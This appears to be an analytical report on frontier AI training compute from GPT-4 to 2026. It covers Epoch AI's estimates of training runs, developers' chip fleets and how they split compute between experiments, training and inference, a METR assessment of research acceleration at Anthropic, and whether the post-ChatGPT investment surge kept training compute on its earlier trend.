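The growth rate of the largest training runs depends heavily on whether xAI is included. Its Grok 2, from August 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 3 took 15 times as much six months later. Without xAI, the largest estimate up to mid-2025 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4 was about 2.5× a year, far below the old trend. Epoch AI marks the Opus 4 estimate as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even 2.5× could be too high.

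The other models on Epoch AI's list are even closer to GPT-4 in training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and given compute figures for 25 of them. Of the 24 besides GPT-4, 21 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, including nine that used less than GPT-4. The median was about 1.3 times GPT-4's compute, while the 4× path had reached more than 20 times. GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused more on post-training.

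These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI often had to guess. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then used the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. It took the median across benchmarks as its estimate. To check the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of one model at a time and tried to recover it, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

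This method tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because it uses a curve fitted to older models and developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI declined to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. Correcting the bias would lower the estimates for recent models, which would strengthen the finding that most of them stayed near GPT-4's training compute.

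The GPT-4.5 estimate is the one most likely to be far too low. Epoch AI lists the model at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with low precision. But if OpenAI had used 100,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the run would have reached about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times as much and more than either Grok 3 or Grok 4. That would mean OpenAI had kept up too, and it would move the record slightly above the 5× path in February 2025, but not far enough to be a clear break.

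A wide gap between the record training run and the rest is also fairly normal. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* counts the notable models each year that used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and finds a median of three since 2010. By Epoch's later estimates, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all passed that threshold in the first half of 2025. However, the leading companies' largest runs stayed near the same size for an unusually long time. On those estimates, the training compute of OpenAI's largest model grew only threefold in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, or about 1.8× a year, compared with the 5.3× a year that Epoch had measured for the company between 2017 and May 2024.

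The answer depends on which series is used. The largest run in the world stayed on the old trend until at least mid-2025, but the typical leading model fell far below it. According to Transformer, earlier GPT generations had each been roughly 100 times as large as the one before. Repeating that every two years would require 10× growth a year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. Repeating it every three years would require 4.6× a year, which matches the old trend. Much of the impression that scaling had stopped came from expecting the two-year schedule to continue.

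### Faster progress without faster compute growth

Evidence from inside a company supports the same conclusion. From August to October 2026, some staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how risky they are, worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

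METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it is very unsure how large the acceleration is and how much AI contributed to it. METR had better data than outsiders do. What Anthropic showed it included "training compute in each domain" and metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a passage from METR's report reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR could therefore check how fast Anthropic's training compute had grown without inferring it from chip counts or benchmark scores.

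Readers cannot repeat that check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

A calculation from public figures shows why METR's conclusion is plausible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, treats a model's ability as depending on "effective compute":

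effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

The multiplier measures how much more each FLOP achieves because of better methods. Its growth rate and that of training compute add when both are measured in powers of ten, as with spending and price-performance. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better methods alone would require the multiplier to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That implies training compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress.

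For training compute alone to double the pace of overall progress, its annual growth in powers of ten would have to triple if compute had supplied half of earlier progress, or quadruple if it had supplied a third. If Anthropic's training compute had been growing 5× a year, it would have needed to grow 5³ = 125× or 5⁴ = 625× in a year. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3×, but even that would have required growth of 13× to 21× in a year. By comparison, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide was growing about 2.5× a year.

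A company can still quickly increase one model's training compute by giving it a bigger share of the company's chips. If Mythos took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, it used about nine times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Claude Opus 4, which came out roughly a year earlier. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, three writers at Scheme argue that the benchmark data fit a one-time jump as well as they fit a lasting acceleration. If one larger training run caused the jump, they think the real speed-up might be only 1.2× to 1.5×.

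Mowshowitz accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. He argues that newer, unreleased models rule this out because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. METR had access to the actual training-compute figures, so its reading of them is a stronger reason to doubt the one-run explanation, though outsiders have to trust that reading.

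METR's finding also covers only the period after ChatGPT. It compares the year since October 2025 with the 19 months before. Anthropic's training compute could have grown faster than its pre-2022 rate in both periods without contradicting METR. The finding is evidence against a late surge in training compute at one company, in the same year that the hyperscalers' capex rose far above its earlier trend.

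It also covers only the compute used in training runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to expand experiment compute, because there were more ideas to test. In his model, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. Allowing for that expansion lowers AI's own share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to under half. If he is right, extra compute did speed up Anthropic's progress, but through experiments that are not counted in the training compute of a released model.

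## Where did the new computing power go?

Most of the world's new AI chips were never used for a record training run. The developers with the most chips used most of them for experiments and inference, and other users probably had more than half of the new chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, owned or rented, five American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The figures for the end of 2024 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are Google's and Meta's AI labs.

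| Developer | End of 2024 (thousand H100e) | End of 2025 (thousand H100e) | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | 3.0× |
| Sum | 1,466 | 6,127 | | 4.2× |

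OpenAI's whole range lies inside DeepMind's, so either could have been the largest.

### How firm the estimates are

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026).

To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a short delay for installation. On its figures, a megawatt supplied to computing equipment can run about 690 H100s, or enough of the newer GB200 chips to equal 1,210 H100s. Because newer chips do more computing per megawatt, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17× in two years, from 103,000 to 1.74 million H100e, while its electrical power grew 9.5×.

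The starting figure of 0.2 gigawatts is rounded from anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25, so power may have grown by as little as 7.4× or as much as 13×. OpenAI's spending can be used as a separate check. At typical rental prices, its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year, close to the estimate from power. But the same method gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, which would lower estimated growth in 2025 from 4.5× to 3.2×.

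The Anthropic estimate starts from the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which could explain the gap. The New Carlisle site alone held about 470,000 H100e, so a total above one million is plausible.

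It is hard to work out how Google and Meta divide their chips, and Epoch AI's estimates for both companies are little better than informed guesses. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. It attributes about 52% of Meta's working chips to Meta's lab and the rest to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

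### Training, experiments and inference

OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 is the best evidence of how a leading developer divides its computing power. According to press reports based on documents for investors, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the spread was two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and brings total research and development (R&D) compute, including training, to $5 billion.

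Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. GPT-4.5 was the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million in total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts this at 9.6% of the company's R&D compute spending. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. "Experiments" is a loose name for this remainder, since it would also include a large run that failed.

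The final runs' share of R&D compute stays small under other assumptions. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years, R&D compute would total $7 billion and the final runs' share of spending would fall to about 7%. Their share of FLOP is higher than their share of spending, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments reached half the utilisation of the final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the computation.

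Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but Z.ai's does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

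OpenAI's division changed in 2025, when it spent roughly half of its compute budget on R&D and half on inference.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D, including final training runs | $5.0 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6× |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | about $8.3 billion | 4.6× |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4× |

About two-thirds of the extra $9.5 billion went to inference. We can roughly convert spending to chips by applying each year's spending shares to the year-end fleet. By this estimate, R&D capacity grew from about 280,000 to 870,000 H100e, while inference capacity grew from 100,000 to 870,000. These figures probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which could increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter.

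OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to expand inference. Friar, its finance chief, reports that annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, almost exactly in step with power capacity. She argues that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. She has a strong incentive to say this because she is raising money for data centres, but the company's spending is consistent with her claim.

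Anthropic still spends most of its compute budget on R&D. Its filing for a stock-market listing shows a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the bill at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Not every developer, then, has followed OpenAI's shift towards inference, but a growing R&D budget is weak evidence of the size of any one training run.

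### The turn to post-training

Developers also changed how they divided computing power within a training run. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make good answers more likely. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found post-training methods that taught models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

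In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would have cost only another $4 million. The new methods could also reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the total about 9-fold, from $202 million to $22 million.

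These dollar amounts are only illustrative. A note in the same article puts GPT-4.5's cost slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4, and the calculation from its cluster size gives $390 million. The argument depends on the tenfold saving in pretraining. Epoch AI calls that figure a rough estimate, based on limited data, and says it varies with the benchmark.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

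GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. More efficient methods explain how a smaller training run could produce a better model, but not why OpenAI didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 or post-train a small model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the chips for experiments. During reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts practice tasks, which takes longer and costs more with a larger model. The developer also has to design the tasks and test the method before committing to a long run. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

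Josh You gave Transformer a similar account. He believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster. He also estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them for customers and experiments.

Competition seems to have pushed developers towards smaller training runs, because these were the quickest way to a better product. Grok 4 supports this reading, since reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its record size.

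OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so both the comparison and the motives are inferences, though the comparison is firmer. The cluster size and training time that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5 give about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at a quarter of their peak 8-bit speed, so GPT-5 could have been a large run by earlier standards and still have used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheap to run, though Epoch AI points out that it could have got one by distilling a large model (training a small model to imitate it).

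When a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller model's total. Counting it could shrink or eliminate the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### Did larger runs return in 2026?

Epoch AI expected the shift to smaller runs to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending that started at $2 million would reach $20 million after four months, matching the cost of pretraining, and $200 million after eight. Tripling post-training would by then mean roughly tripling the whole budget, so further gains would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that training runs would start growing again and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It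 said a shortage of good pretraining data or practice tasks could prevent this.

The public evidence on 2026 models does not settle whether the prediction was right. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed models is limited after early 2025. Guesses that Anthropic's Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP would fit a return to larger runs, but they are based on the assumption that Anthropic used the chips available to it, which is what we are trying to find out.

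A shortage of chips, at least, no longer limits OpenAI. The middle of the range for GPT-4.5, 63,000 H100s, is equal to less than 4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

### Who has the rest

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100e, but buyers had not yet switched all of them on. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. The five developers' 6.1 million H100e would be 38% of the running total in the first case and 51% in the second. OpenAI had 10–15% of the running total.

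The developers with the most advanced models often don't own the chips they use. Hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google had about 25% of the world total and Meta a little over 10%, leaving roughly 35% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Anthropic may come to own more, since its listing documents include plans for its own data centres and up to $567 billion of compute spending (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

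Renting lets computing power move between developers without anyone making a new chip. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company had built for its own models, now serves a competitor. Six months' rent is more than Anthropic's entire cloud bill for 2025.

Nobody has a full breakdown of how the chips outside the five developers are used. Epoch AI suggests they are used by smaller language-model companies, by businesses that run freely downloadable models, and for video, biology and robotics systems. Google and Meta also use a lot of computing power for recommendations. Advertising at this scale can justify a large budget by itself, and Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business rather than to generative AI.

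Some of the remainder belongs to Chinese developers, which Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing power do not yet cover. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power has been rising. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, while the five fleets together grew 4.2×. Measured against all chips sold, their share rose from about 22% to 31%. The true change could be larger or smaller, because the 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

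Developers' fleets cannot keep growing faster than the world's stock of computing power for long. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of that stock and quadruple their fleets each year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, their fleets could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

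### A company's fleet and a single training run

Two shares connect the size of a developer's fleet to the computation in its final training runs:

compute in final runs = total compute used × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D

For OpenAI in 2024, the spending shares were 74% and 9.6%, so about 7% of its compute budget (74% × 9.6%) went to final training runs. OpenAI split that 7% among several released models, though GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of it.

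A fall in R&D's share of a company's fleet, or in final training runs' share of R&D, can cancel out much of the fleet's growth. OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5× in 2025, but its R&D capacity grew only about 3× because R&D's share fell from 74% to about 50%. If GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, the final runs' share of R&D probably fell too.

Running at a quarter of its peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, more than 50 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100e could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, and so use far more computing power than GPT-4 needed without training a larger model.

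## Would training compute have slowed without the surge?

The compute used in the largest training runs stayed close to its earlier trend while budgets for computing power multiplied. Without the surge, a lack of money might have slowed that growth. Or perhaps the largest runs would have grown anyway, and the surge mainly paid for inference and experiments.

Some researchers expected a slowdown well before ChatGPT. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) used Google's cloud prices to estimate the cost of continuing a trend in which the compute used in the largest training run doubled every 3.4 months (11.5× a year). A run on that trend would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than the yearly output of the US economy by mid-2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at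 the latest. Epoch AI also assumed that growth would slow, and asked how soon it would return to the older doubling time of about 20 months, or 1.5× a year.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend they studied would break. It implied a training run of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021, and no known model passed that level until 2025. But the slower trend of 4–5× growth a year requires far less money. If costs grow 3.5× a year from the $40 million that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a run would not cost $13 billion until late 2027. Their forecast is therefore weak evidence that the slower trend was also about to break.

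### Dollars and computation per dollar

Training compute equals the dollars spent on a run times the FLOP each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) calculates FLOP per dollar from the price of a chip:

FLOP per dollar = (peak speed ÷ price) × share of peak reached × working life

This calculation assumes that developers run their chips at 35% of peak speed and replace them after two years. An H100 bought for $30,000 then supplies about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so training Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would use up about $340 million worth of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run cost $500 million, including other hardware and energy.

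Growth in cost (3.5× a year) and in price-performance (1.49×) multiply to 5.2×, which already accounts for the observed 5×. Longer training runs do not need a factor of their own, because the cost includes them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge each run for the value its chips lose while it uses them:

cost of chips ≈ value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

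A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as better ones come out. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses twice the chip-hours, so it costs twice as much. The 5.2× already includes the growth in run length, and multiplying by that growth would count it twice.

Splitting training compute into physical quantities instead of dollars makes run length a separate factor. For large models since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, run length 1.53× and speed per chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest.

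The 3.5× cost figure is less certain than its close fit suggests. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown only 2.4× a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0× to 2.9×) for models among the ten largest at release. The rate was about 3× without models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost they had to estimate from production costs. Their data cover all kinds of models and end in 2023, while Epoch AI's 5× is for language models since 2020.

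Epoch AI's cost estimates for individual models allow a more direct comparison of record runs before and after ChatGPT.

| Yearly growth | Training compute | Cost of the run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | 4.5× | 2.9× | 1.5× |
| GPT-4 (2023) to Grok 4 (2025) | 3.9× | 3.0× | 1.3× |

Spending on the record training run grew about 3× a year in both periods. These estimates are rough. GPT-3's cost is rounded to $2 million, and that rounding alone means the first period's rate could be anywhere from 2.7× to 3.2×. Even so, the estimates show no sign that developers suddenly became willing to spend more on a single run.

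### If spending had grown 28% a year

If spending per run after GPT-4 had instead grown only as fast as total hyperscaler capex did in 2020–22 (28% a year), training compute would have grown 1.28 × 1.49 = 1.9× a year. After three years it would have been 7 times its starting level, compared with 125 times at 5× a year. That 18-fold gap is equivalent to nearly two years of growth at the old rate.

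On this path, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 used. The next table gives the results for other rates of spending growth.

| Spending per run, growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Training compute, growth per year | Compute after three years | Shortfall against 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat budgets | 1.5× | 3× | 38-fold |
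| 1.28× | Hyperscaler capex, 2020–22 | 1.9× | 7× | 18-fold |
| 1.6× | Large-scale models, 2015–22 | 2.4× | 13× | 9-fold |
| 2.4× | Ten largest models, 2016–23 | 3.6× | 46× | 3-fold |
| 3.5× | Epoch AI's current estimate | 5.2× | 142× | none |

The 1.6× annual growth in cost comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study of 25 large-scale systems, and its 90% interval is 1.3× to 2.5×. The sample includes two very expensive early systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which make later growth look slower.

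The 28% assumption is pessimistic because training runs were a tiny part of hyperscaler capex before ChatGPT, and their cost was growing much faster than the total. A better guess is that developers would have tried to continue their own earlier growth of 2.4–3× a year. To do so, they would have needed either new investors or a bigger share of existing budgets.

The estimates in all the rows also depend on price-performance improving at the same rate without the surge. Chips might have been cheaper in a slower market, since scarcity raises prices. Lohn and Musser report that excess demand during an earlier shortage pushed graphics chips to two or three times their list price. But Nvidia would also have had less revenue to spend on developing the next generation. Improvement was also slower at first than the average of 1.49×. Epoch AI measured only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. With budgets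 growing 28%, training compute would have grown less than 1.4× a year over that period.

### A larger share of a small budget

A developer can train a larger model without a larger budget if it cuts other spending. OpenAI's spending before the surge suggests how much it could have cut. TweakTown relays a Fortune estimate that the company spent about $416 million on computing and data in 2022 and $89 million on staff. The estimate puts total costs at $544.5 million, which is consistent with the loss of around $540 million that Woo and Efrati report in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*, citing people who knew the company's finances.

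OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. The training run cost an estimated $40 million, about a tenth of OpenAI's computing and data budget. In the table, that budget is assumed to grow by 28% a year, and the cost of a record training run by a factor of 3.5 a year.

| Year | Computing and data budget ($ million) | Cost of a record run ($ million) | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 416 | 40 | 10% |
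| 2023 | 532 | 140 | 26% |
| 2024 | 682 | 490 | 72% |
| 2025 | 872 | 1,715 | 197% |

By this arithmetic, OpenAI could have paid for a record run fairly easily in 2023. In 2024 it could have paid for one only by giving up most of its experiments and nearly all its service to customers. By 2025 the run would have cost twice its whole budget. If costs had grown 3× a year, as they did between the actual record models, the 2025 run would have cost $1.1 billion, still too much.

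These cost estimates may be too low for a company that rents its chips. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average as those from their own method, though a large customer like OpenAI would get a discount. At double the cost, the 2024 run would already have been unaffordable.

In reality OpenAI did not have to make this choice. Its compute bill reached $16.3 billion in 2025, 39 times what it spent on computing and data in 2022, or growth of 3.4× a year. A training run as expensive as Grok 4's would have taken about 3% of the 2025 bill. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, so both budgets have grown about as fast as the cost of record runs.

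The largest technology companies could have afforded much more. Alphabet's spending on property and equipment would have reached about $52 billion in 2024 if it had grown 28% a year from 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion by March 2025, about 14% of that sum. Google could also have used such a system for other work after a training run, but it might not have chosen to build one without ChatGPT.

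Existing machines might also have had some spare capacity. The supercomputer study found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If their speed had grown only 1.9× a year from late 2022, while runs kept getting longer, training compute could still have grown 5× a year for about three and a half years before a record run needed the entire largest system.

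That probably overstates the spare capacity. The company with the largest system was not always the one training the largest model, and developers also needed their machines to run experiments and serve customers. xAI had no spare capacity left by early 2025, because training Grok 3 probably occupied the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 for more than three months.

### How long a run can usefully last

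A developer can devote a larger share of its yearly computing power to one model by using more of its chips or using them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for language models among the five largest at release has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×). It expects that runs longer than about nine months will not be worthwhile.

The reason is the cost of starting early. If the release date is fixed, each extra month of training means starting a month sooner, with older methods and older chips. Epoch AI assumes that better methods make each FLOP 3× as useful every year and that price-performance improves 1.35× a year. For a run of *L* years, the useful computation is then proportional to:

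*L* × (3 × 1.35)^(−*L*)

This is largest when the length *L* = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The best length depends mostly on how fast methods improve, and would be under six months if they improved 6× a year.

A run that used all of a developer's chips for 8.6 months would take 72% of its computing power for the year. The OpenAI calculation happens to give the same share for 2024, so even a company willing to give up all other uses of its chips during the run could hardly have stayed on the old trend past 2024.

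Epoch AI's trend in run length reaches the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6× (5 ÷ 1.4). Developers could make up the difference by building larger clusters faster or by spreading one run across several sites. Epoch AI thinks they could also add newly bought chips during a run, which would weaken the case for waiting.

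### Why a rising share runs out

Even with the surge, the largest runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. A record run that grows 5× a year while new capacity grows 2.5× a year doubles its share of that new capacity every year:

5 ÷ 2.5 = 2

Chipmakers sold the equivalent of roughly 13 million H100s in 2025, which could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year at a quarter of peak speed. Training Grok 4 took about 0.24% of that. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 8% after five years and 100% in just under nine.

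No single developer gets all the new chips, so the limit comes sooner. A developer that received a tenth of them would be using all of its new capacity for a single run after about five and a half years, around the end of 2030. If it reserved half of its new capacity for customers, it would reach that point a year earlier. From then on, its largest run could grow only about as fast as its supply of chips.

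The same limit applies to a developer's whole fleet. Epoch AI notes that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing power, their compute can keep growing 4× a year only if AI capex more than doubles every year. AI capex may reach $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would then be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. In May 2026, Epoch AI still saw several years of headroom. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending, while worldwide capacity was growing more slowly.

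### Did the trend need the money?

There is a good case that the training compute record would have kept rising for a while on plans that predate ChatGPT. The cost of record-setting runs was already growing about 3× a year. Epoch AI's 2023 study, whose data end in July 2022, extrapolated from earlier models and forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $380 million in 2025, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The study appeared two months after ChatGPT and its author adjusted the forecast by judgement, so it may not fully reflect what people expected before the surge. Still, Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million is close enough to the forecast that it is hard to attribute a run of that size to the surge.

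Most developers did not use the new money to stay on the old trend. By July 2025 the slow-spending path would have reached about 4.5 times GPT-4's training compute, but most leading models released by then had used less than three times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI put most of the increase in its 2025 compute budget into inference. According to Cottier and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024, but none of Epoch AI's cost estimates reaches that level by mid-2025.

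However, the record is hard to explain without new money. xAI, which trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, did not exist before ChatGPT. Without its models, the largest estimates of training compute grew only about 2.5× a year from GPT-4 to mid-2025. Another company might have taken xAI's place, but matching Grok 4 in 100 days would have taken about 740,000 A100s running at a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed. At the late-2022 rate, Nvidia would have needed more than a year and a half to sell that many.

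Budgets from before ChatGPT were probably enough for record training runs through 2023, and into 2024 for a hyperscaler willing to concentrate its chips. By 2025, the independent developers, which were setting most of the records, could not have stayed on the trend without much more money. So the surge probably kept training compute on trend from about 2025, although only a small part of the money went to the runs that kept it there.

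Dated documents could show whether training compute would have slowed without the surge better than growth rates can. If a developer had signed a contract before December 2022 for tens of thousands of chips to arrive in 2023 or 2024, the surge would have contributed little to the training runs on those chips. The same would be true if an internal budget from 2022 already included $100 million or $500 million for a successor to GPT-4. If planned chip purchases and training budgets instead levelled off, or depended on funding that investors had not yet promised, the surge would explain more of the later growth in compute.

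The more recent large compute deals come too late for this test. Epoch AI lists, for example, OpenAI's agreement with Amazon in February 2026 and Anthropic's expansions with Amazon and Google that April. The most useful contracts would be the 2021 and 2022 ones between OpenAI and Microsoft, with delivery dates and chip numbers, because OpenAI held the record when ChatGPT came out and Microsoft was already building for larger models.

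## How much of the rise was caused by ChatGPT?

The five hyperscalers' total capex fell slightly in 2023 and did not exceed its earlier trend until 2025. Chip sales jumped within months of ChatGPT's launch, but ChatGPT was not the only cause. Industry analysts still often credit it with the whole investment surge. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that hyperscalers' quarterly capex and new capacity had "ballooned" since the launch, and the investment firm GSFM writes that ChatGPT "almost immediately ignited a capex surge".

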